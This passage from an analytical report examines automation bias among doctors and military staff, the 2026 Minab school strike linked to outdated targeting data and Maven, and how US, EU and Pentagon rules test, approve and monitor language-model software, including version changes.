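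Fluent wording probably makes mistakes harder to catch, because a language model writes an invented finding as smoothly as a true one. This is still a conjecture, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified tested directly.

The catch rate also differs between kinds of error. Suppose the 5% consists of 3% that contradict the record and 2% that repeat a mistake in it. Reviewers who compare drafts with the record might catch 90% of the first kind but none of the second. Their overall catch rate would be 54%. Of the 2.3% that remained, 2 percentage points would be mistakes copied from the record, so checking more carefully against the same record could remove at most another 0.3 points.

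### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

The last column of the table applies the results to the earlier example of 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. An error counts as caught if the reviewer gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion.

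| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors left from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 40 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 38 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 27 |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Automation bias doesn't explain all of those mistakes, because the radiologists would have misread some of the images without any advice. The product was also imaginary, and it gave ratings rather than a language model's prose. Its error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. If rarer errors are harder to catch, the same radiologists might have caught an even smaller share of a more accurate tool's errors.

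In another simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure must refer to the odds unless fewer than one in ten diagnoses were right without advice, but it shows why hospitals want such tools despite the harm from wrong advice.

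*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found significant automation bias among physicians who used a leading language model, even when the model was wrong.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a randomised study using written cases, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites this result and a later trial that found a modest improvement. Doctors in the same hospital can therefore reject some correct suggestions and accept some wrong ones.

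Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring about whether reviewers accept output blindly. Some hospitals have piloted software that drafts replies to patients' messages, often with GPT-4. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in these pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used before sending them. But a doctor can shorten a draft and make it friendlier while leaving a wrong dose in place, and the usual measures in these studies, such as how much of the text changed, don't show whether the edits corrected errors.

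*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a chatbot supported some doctors' consultations. The researchers trained a classifier to tell those doctors' notes from the others', and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the model's text. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a test of whole sets of notes could miss a doctor who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty.

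### Friend or enemy aircraft?

In the largest military experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten images of partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they attributed it to an AI or a human analyst.

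People with the least background in AI changed their answers in about 20% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. People also changed their answers more often on the harder images.

The "AI" in the experiment was a label on a short recommendation, not a language model, and participants had no summary to read or sources to open. Half of the recommendation conditions contained correct advice, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice images when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have a sensible reason to listen to advice, so the results are weaker evidence about experienced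 analysts.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the other group. A summary table in the same paper gives 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar. The cadets also responded more to information about the adviser's quality, and switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

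Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who know the answer need advice less. If so, an army would gain more from training analysts in their own subject than from teaching them the limits of AI.

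On the easier images, where participants could have checked the answer themselves, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. That 9% is a share of all these trials, including those with correct advice. If the advice was wrong in half of them, people followed about 18% of the wrong recommendations.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts of the dead range from more than 150 to nearly 200.

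The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. The fullest account of it is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the inquiry and said they could share only some of what they knew. They describe small failures that accumulated, with no single catastrophic decision.

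The earliest failure was that the US targeting database still listed the school as a military facility. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) reports that satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance. Bloomberg describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In an image from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard.

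At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the official targeting database, according to an earlier Bloomberg report (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, said the database had "long-standing deficiencies", and its replacement is years late.

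The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to several minutes.

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told Bloomberg, though it isn't clear why. Palantir's spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users of such tools often have a different understanding from the one in the contract.

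If these accounts are right, staff showed the second kind of automation bias by taking the absence of a warning about the school as a sign that a person or system had checked it. They could make this mistake without believing any false statement from the software.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm units by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. These teams check that targets are military sites and help compile lists of places not to strike, including schools, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Central Command's team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether it would have raised questions about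 the site.

The reporting does not show that a language model caused the error. The officials blame too much reliance on "the artificial intelligence embedded in Maven", which could mean several systems, and the false entry was older than any of the language models in Maven. A commander working from a paper list drawn from the same database could have made the same mistake. Maven may have added speed and a reason to assume that somebody had already checked.

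Parts of this account may change. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review to help determine what happened. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

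### Is a human in the loop enough?

The usual assurance about military AI is that people make the decisions, and at Minab they did. Bloomberg lists six groups that traditionally take part in the process: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each group caught 60% of errors independently of the others, six reviews would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.02%, or one target in 5,000.

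But reviewers who read the same database entry aren't independent. If each lawyer or commander sees "naval facility" and has no other evidence, the sixth review adds almost nothing to the first. One person with a recent satellite image would have been more useful than all of them. An optional step called target vetting is meant to address this by having officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Central Command vetted targets before the campaign, but the school was still on the list.

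Human review is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. A reviewer can be a very good safeguard if they have information the software lacks and time to use it. For example, a doctor may remember the consultation, and a nurse may be able to ask the patient which medicines she takes.

Several changes to the work seem to help. One is having people form their own judgment before they see the machine's. AI Consult works roughly this way, and errors fell in the Kenyan trial, but no group there saw the model's plan first, so the trial doesn't prove that the order mattered. In the aircraft experiments, every participant gave an answer before getting advice, and some still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

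A second way to help reviewers catch mistakes is to make the output easy to check. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations written by the software are a poor substitute because they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes. A model that has misread a scan can give fluent reasons for its misreading, but a reviewer who looks at the scan might see the mistake. If a target file labels a building a "storehouse", showing the date of the latest image beside the label would probably help the reviewer more than a paragraph on why the model is confident.

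Training is the third, and the evidence for it is suggestive. The cadets did better than the public, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they also learn how to use it. But training can't give reviewers a document they don't have, so a course on automation bias would not have shown the analyst's 2019 remark to the people who chose the targets.

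Software can do some of the reviewing. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies a person may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This sensible fix could have caught the Minab error if it had access to recent images or the analyst's remark. It also makes the staff's old assumption partly true, which is risky. If the software finds half of the stale entries, but staff who used to find half of them stop looking, the same number will get through.

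A hospital or command can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in practice files and counting how many they find. The files should look like ordinary work, and the errors should include omissions and outdated records as well as invented facts. Errors should also be rare, because reviewers who expect a mistake on every page will look harder than usual. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate c is 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points. If 5% of outputs contain an error (p = 5%), reviewers would then miss between 13 and 27 errors in 1,000 outputs.

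## How is such software tested and approved when the model cannot be inspected?

A programmer can read a dose calculator's code to check whether it can exceed the permitted maximum. If one line caps the dose at 50 milligrams, a few tests around that number are enough to show that the cap works for every patient, because the same line handles them all. A language model's weights contain no such line, and a small change in a question's wording can change the answer. Most vendors also don't have the weights. Testers can only run the product on test cases and count its errors, so their conclusion depends on how many cases they try and where those cases come from.

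### What a run of correct answers proves

Take a hospital that tries a tool on n cases, picked at random from its ordinary work, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The hospital can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives an upper bound of

p ≈ 3/n

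because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 135 clean cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.2%. A hospital that sends 50,000 discharge letters a year could then be sending about 1,100 with an error. The test is also easy to pass by luck. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time would get through 135 cases without an error about once in four attempts.

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error among them raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 1,000 (4.7 divided by the number of cases). The hospital would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring the bound back down to 1 in 1,000. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check a letter, checking 3,000 letters takes 500 hours.

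The formula also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, 135 clean cases count as only 81, and the bound rises from 2.2% to 3.7%. Many medical studies don't produce a count that the formula can use. In the studies reviewed by Yang, Ko and Woo, evaluators commonly rated answers on five-point scales, and a hospital can't work out how many letters were wrong from an average accuracy of 4.5 out of 5.

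### Why the bound may not hold

The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If 30 of 3,000 test files were translated reports and the tool got every file right, its error rate on translated reports could still be 10% (3/30). An analyst who reads only translated reports should use that figure.

Conditions can also change after the test. Probasco and colleagues recall that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia. A hospital can test software on last month's patients, who will resemble next month's, but an army has no cases from its next war to test on. The problem is older than language models. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational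 models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

Test questions can leak into a model's training text, in which case a right answer may show only that the model has seen the question. If 40 of the 135 cases had leaked, the other 95 would support a weaker bound of 3.2%. The tester usually can't tell which ones leaked, because the developer doesn't publish the training text. Published benchmarks carry this risk, and so does a private test that a hospital sends to a hosted model, unless the contract forbids the developer from training on it.

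The test result becomes weaker evidence still when the model is updated, because an update that improves average performance can introduce errors on one kind of case. A hospital that wants the same assurance has to repeat the test for each new version. With four versions a year and 500 hours of checking for each, this takes about one full-time clinician. Several hospitals could share the work, but their pooled cases would be less representative of each hospital's patients.

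### How the medical standard treats bought-in software

Medical device makers have long used components that they didn't write and couldn't inspect, such as operating systems and databases. IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, calls such a component "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers older software without adequate development records and generally available software that wasn't developed for medical devices, such as a general-purpose language model.

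The standard requires the device maker to put controls around the component, with stricter controls where a failure could cause more harm, but not to prove that the component is free of faults. The maker records the component's name, manufacturer and exact version. For all but the least dangerous software, it also records what the component must do, what hardware and software the component needs, and which of its published faults could endanger a patient. The maker needs a procedure for deciding on upgrades and patches, and for coping when the supplier stops supporting the component.

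Each of these steps is harder with a language model. If a maker specifies that a database must return the record matching a patient number, a failure is obvious. If the requirement is "Summarise the admission without leaving out anything important", doctors can disagree about whether a letter meets it. Database suppliers publish lists of known bugs with the conditions that trigger each one. A model developer's safety report gives error rates on tests, but the maker can't use these to predict which patients the next error will affect. The version number is informative only if the host doesn't change the model behind it.

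A maker can still follow the standard by assuming the model will sometimes fail and designing the product so that those failures do little harm. For example, the product could calculate the dose with ordinary code and use the model only to explain it.

### Decision support that escapes US review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but much hospital software never reaches it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance on that exemption, sets out four criteria, all of which a function has to meet:

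- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, so software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

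The FDA's examples of exempt functions include patient summaries and discharge papers. The discharge letter with the wrong dose of prednisolone could therefore come from a product that no regulator had reviewed.

Software that gives a doctor only one recommendation fails the third criterion, because the FDA reads the law as covering options, not directives. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. For example, a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and recent hospital stays can qualify. The agency made this change in January 2026, along with others that eased enforcement, without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts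 complaints that the previous version, from 2022, added conditions with no basis in the law and held back innovation; one of the critics now chairs the Senate's health committee.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack can avoid review, but not if it predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

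The fourth criterion fits language models badly. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe how the algorithm was built and validated, and on what data, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their own patients. A vendor that bought its model can describe the guidelines its product searches and its own test results, but it usually can't describe the training text in that detail because the model's developer hasn't disclosed it. The recommendation isn't binding, and vendors may use other methods, such as linking each claim to its source, although links don't show what the software left out.

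The exemption therefore depends on the doctor catching the errors. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. Their task wouldn't have qualified for the exemption, because it involved images, but the result is a reason to doubt that doctors will catch errors just because they can review the advice.

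### Generative devices and the one reported clearance

The FDA is still deciding how to review devices that contain a generative model. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes as a request for views on 26 questions, not as guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

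The FDA's discussion paper proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs its user or acts on its own, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be (Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper*, 2026). It also proposes a "competency assessment" that borrows from the training of physicians. A device would first be tested outside the clinic, and evidence from clinical settings would then have to confirm the results (National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). For the clinical evidence, depending on the risk, a company might run the device on past patients' data, run it on current patients without showing anyone the output, have clinicians review its answers, or conduct a clinical study (National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*).

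Running the device silently on current patients is probably the best of the four. It uses the hospital's real mix of cases, which can't have been in the model's training text, and an error harms nobody. However, it can't show whether doctors would notice the errors.

The FDA's paper also names limited visibility into third-party models as a risk, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. One possible remedy is a master file, in which a supplier gives confidential information directly to the FDA and device makers refer to it without seeing it. The regulator could then learn more about a model than the company that builds on it. But a master file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). That seems right, since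 two products with the same model can have very different error rates.

After approval, the maker might periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for performance drift. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that the FDA asks whether software could do some of this supervision. Such software could check far more outputs than clinicians can, but it would tend to miss errors it shares with the device.

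Updates are the hardest part of testing and approval. Device makers can already agree with the FDA on a change control plan that sets out what they will alter and how they will test it, but they can't write one for changes that another company hasn't announced. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that in its paper the FDA treats updates by a third-party developer as a separate source of change and asks how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide the monitoring.

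At least one product with a language model appears to have cleared FDA review. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports from the FDA's database that the agency cleared UpDoc's insulin-management app on 23 December 2025. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance six months later and called the app the first medical device software to use language models that talk to patients. But MedTech Dive writes that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

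The design of the app may explain the contradiction. The model talks with the patient by voice or text, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. A reviewer can inspect that algorithm because it is ordinary code. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The model could still do harm by mishearing a blood sugar reading, but it has fewer chances to make a harmful error than a model that chose the dose itself. The clearance took 85 days from filing, judging by the dates in IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. It is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a model that diagnoses.

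Two products that come closer to that have only a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not allow them to be sold. Both draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to correct.

### What European law adds

European law has no exemption as broad as the American one. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa at least, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill the patient. Devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the manufacturer's documents and clinical evidence, and the manufacturer needs its approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance. If the software uses another company's model, the notified body normally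 sees no more of that model than the manufacturer does.

The best-known reported example is Prof. Valmed, an assistant that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from a curated collection of medical documents. Its German maker, Validated Medical Information, announced in 2025 that the product had received a class IIb certificate. The certificate shows that a manufacturer can get such a product through the European system, but it doesn't give hospitals an error rate. The regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

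Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its size and design, the formats it accepts, the technical means of building it into a product, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale before August 2025. Developers of open-weight models are mostly exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

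The list is useful to a device maker, but it doesn't include error rates on medical tasks or a record of known faults, which the SOUP method needs most. The maker still has to measure those itself.

A second set of duties will apply to medical products that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI devices that a notified body must assess. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the product is accurate and robust. A maker and its supplier will also have to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier provides. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Until then, a device maker gets the developer's standard documents and whatever else it can negotiate. Separate software that sorts emergency patients by urgency has to comply from 2 December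 2027. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Chat tools in US veterans' clinics

Many clinicians use general chat tools that no regulator treats as medical software. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, gives its staff two that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA's inspector general first warned in January 2026, in VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that using these tools might endanger patients, and published the full findings in June in VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

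The inspectors found that the department could not measure how much its clinicians used the tools for patient care. They also found a library of 135 sets of instructions for the tools that staff had shared. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising patients' care. Nobody tested these instructions centrally, although the tests on mock consultations showed that differences in wording can change the error rate many times over.

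The department was also piloting a purpose-built scribe that listens to consultations and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", a US government category that requires testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. Many staff used the chat tools for much the same job, but the department didn't class those tools as high-impact, so none of these safeguards applied to them. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool can write a new entry in a patient's record.

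One official explained the approach by telling the inspectors that government guidance was to keep bureaucratic oversight to a minimum and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The government's policy memorandum does call for removing needless barriers, but it also requires agencies to manage risk in proportion to its size. A nurse who pastes a record into a chat tool can check that one summary, but only the department could notice if the tool made the same mistake in fifty clinics.

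The department had no way of noticing errors made by AI chat tools. Its staff report medical errors and near misses to a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and inspectors who searched that system found no mention of AI. But the form had no category for AI, the department couldn't identify which notes a chat tool had helped to write, and a safety manager might file a report under the patient's injury without knowing that a tool was involved. The 3/n rule therefore can't be applied to the search result to estimate how often the tools err.

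The VA OIG recommended that the department define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, consider giving the chat tools the scribe's safeguards, and add AI to the existing safety programmes. The department accepted the last two recommendations outright and the first in principle, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. It also plans to add an AI category to the reporting form. The inspectors didn't report any injury from the tools. They used Copilot Chat to go through interviews and documents, and checked its output against the originals.

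### Testing at the Pentagon

No outside regulator approves American military software, so the Pentagon sets its own tests. It has published long guidance on the responsible use of AI, which Probasco and colleagues reduce to three questions for a commander: whether everyone understands what the system is for, whether its data support its conclusions, and how people interpret its output. The first is the hardest to answer for a language model. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed plans and sent commands to drones. They do not object to language models as such, but they want developers to limit each product to a defined set of tasks, because users will otherwise use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Each task needs a separate test, with its own 3/n bound on the failure rate.

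The Pentagon's 2026 policy prioritizes speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, its January AI strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that Congress hasn't written into law.

President Trump then issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June. It orders agencies to make advanced models available "without delay" and gives them 120 days to speed up purchasing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from caution to rapid adoption. Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires deployment within a month, but its text sets no such deadline.

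Assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and suppliers must not be able to make material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for rechecking a system while it is in use. White House officials will review the methods, and the government will publish them only "where appropriate". Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. Their objection is slightly too strong, since the memorandum does assign the writing of the test methods, but it doesn't say who has to test a particular product or what result would stop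 its release. The civil-liberties group EPIC says that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)).

The department now has fewer independent testers. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major systems under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45, arguing that some of its functions were redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

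### Is a month long enough?

There is a serious case for approving new models quickly. The White House argues that earlier rules kept the best tools from American forces and left them dangerously dependent on single vendors, while rivals continued to deploy their own. Delay can also lead to more errors. For example, if a staff prepares 1,000 files a day with a model that gets 4% of them wrong, and a new model would get 2% wrong, each day of waiting produces 20 extra faulty files. A six-month test would produce about 3,600. By the end of the test, the developer may have released an even better model.

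This argument assumes that the new model is better at the job. Often it will be, but GPT-5 accepted planted medical details more often than the older GPT-4o had in the same group's earlier test. The staff therefore has to find out whether its own update is an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, it would need to test about 1,140 files with each model. If checking a file takes ten minutes, checking the new model's output takes 190 hours, or about a week for five people.

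A month is therefore long enough to test a new model on one task, if the staff has the files, the right answers and the five people ready before the model arrives. Testing every model on every task is a much bigger job. In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, there would be 32 releases a year, and testing them all on ten tasks would take about 35 people working full time. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon hasn't expanded its testing capacity to match.

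They call the removal of old barriers to rapid adoption long overdue, but argue that poor testing will slow adoption, because users stop trusting a tool when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then work around it. They also point out that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Their argument is persuasive where the files concern targets. For a tool that drafts routine emails, releasing the new model at once and fixing problems as users report them may well be the better policy. The 30-day rule would be easier to defend if it distinguished between these two uses.

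### Who tests, and who can stop

The table compares the usual arrangements. US government hospitals, such as the VA's, are a partial exception to the second column because federal policy requires tests for any tool they class as high-impact.

| | US medical device | US hospital software outside device review | EU medical device, class IIa or higher | US military software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The manufacturer; the FDA reviews the evidence | The vendor and the hospital, as far as they choose | The manufacturer; a notified body reviews the evidence | The vendor and the military's own testers |
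| What the public can see | Usually a summary of the FDA's decision | Whatever the vendor publishes | Little about performance, except for implants and class III | Very little; even the test methods may stay secret |
| What triggers a retest | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No general rule | A change that could affect safety or performance | The government must approve material changes; no public rule requires a retest |
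| Who can halt use | The FDA, the manufacturer or the hospital | The vendor or the hospital | National authorities, the manufacturer or the hospital | The chain of command |

Medical devices have a reviewer who doesn't profit from the sale and can order the product off the market. Exempt hospital software and military software have no such reviewer. Inspectors general and Congress can investigate the Pentagon, but usually after the fact, and the officials who can halt a tool are often under orders to adopt it quickly.

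The FDA and the Pentagon also treat urgency in opposite ways. The FDA withdraws its exemption when a doctor has to act fast, because nobody can properly check advice in a few seconds. The Pentagon relies on human review as its main safeguard even when operations move as fast as the strikes on Iran. The military can't simply copy the FDA's rule, because war leaves less time than most medicine does. But a commander who can't allow more time for review has a stronger reason to demand testing beforehand.

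Whoever has the power to halt a tool also needs to know when something has gone wrong. Both sectors could cheaply help with this by having the software label every output with the product, model version and date. After a bad discharge letter or a wrong target, investigators could find every other output from the same version and check those first.

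## What happens when the supplier changes, restricts or withdraws the model?

A test result applies only to the version of the model that the hospital or command tested, and another company usually decides how long that version stays available. The table lists five ways the customer can lose access to that version.

| Event | What the customer notices | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent change: a different version runs under the same name | Nothing at first, then perhaps longer drafts or unfamiliar errors | Have the vendor pin a dated version, and rerun a fixed set of cases regularly |
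| Announced replacement: a new version becomes the standard one | A notice, which may reach only the vendor | Stay on the old version until the new one has passed the same tests |
| Retirement: the host stops running the old version | A date, after which requests fail or go to another model | Finish the replacement before that date |
| Outage: the model stops responding | An error message or an empty draft | Work by hand, or switch to a backup tested in advance |
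| Refusal: the model declines a task | A message, or a draft with a part missing | Ask the developer for a suitable variant, or send such tasks elsewhere |

### Version pinning and its limit

Developers commonly offer a model under both a general name, which points to the newest version, and a dated name, which always points to the same version. Using the dated name is called version pinning. A vendor that uses the general name gets all improvements without any work, but its customers are also exposed to any new faults.

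*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programs it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that expects bare code can't run code with them. A similar change in the output of a model used in a hospital product could make a form reject a correct dose.

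Those versions are old, but newer models can also get worse at a particular task. In the planted-detail tests by Omar's group, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o without a cautionary instruction and better with one. The two models were tested in separate studies, so small differences mean little. Still, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would probably have helped a hospital whose vendor had written such an instruction, and might have hurt one whose vendor hadn't.

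Pinning covers only the model, so the vendor can still rewrite the instructions it gives the model. As Asgari's mock consultations showed, this can change the error rate many times over. A hospital can watch for changes to either the model or the instructions by running the same 200 cases through the product every week. If it normally finds 8 errors, chance alone can easily move the count by about three, so this check catches only large changes, such as a jump to 16, and would miss a rise to 10.

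A pinned version also has a retirement date, because running old models occupies computers that the host wants for new ones. If the developer gives 60 days' notice, a clinician working full time has about 340 hours to test the replacement. That is enough to check whether the new model has halved a 4% error rate, which takes 190 hours, but not to show that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, which takes 500. For the second check, the hospital would need several checkers, or test cases with known answers prepared in advance.

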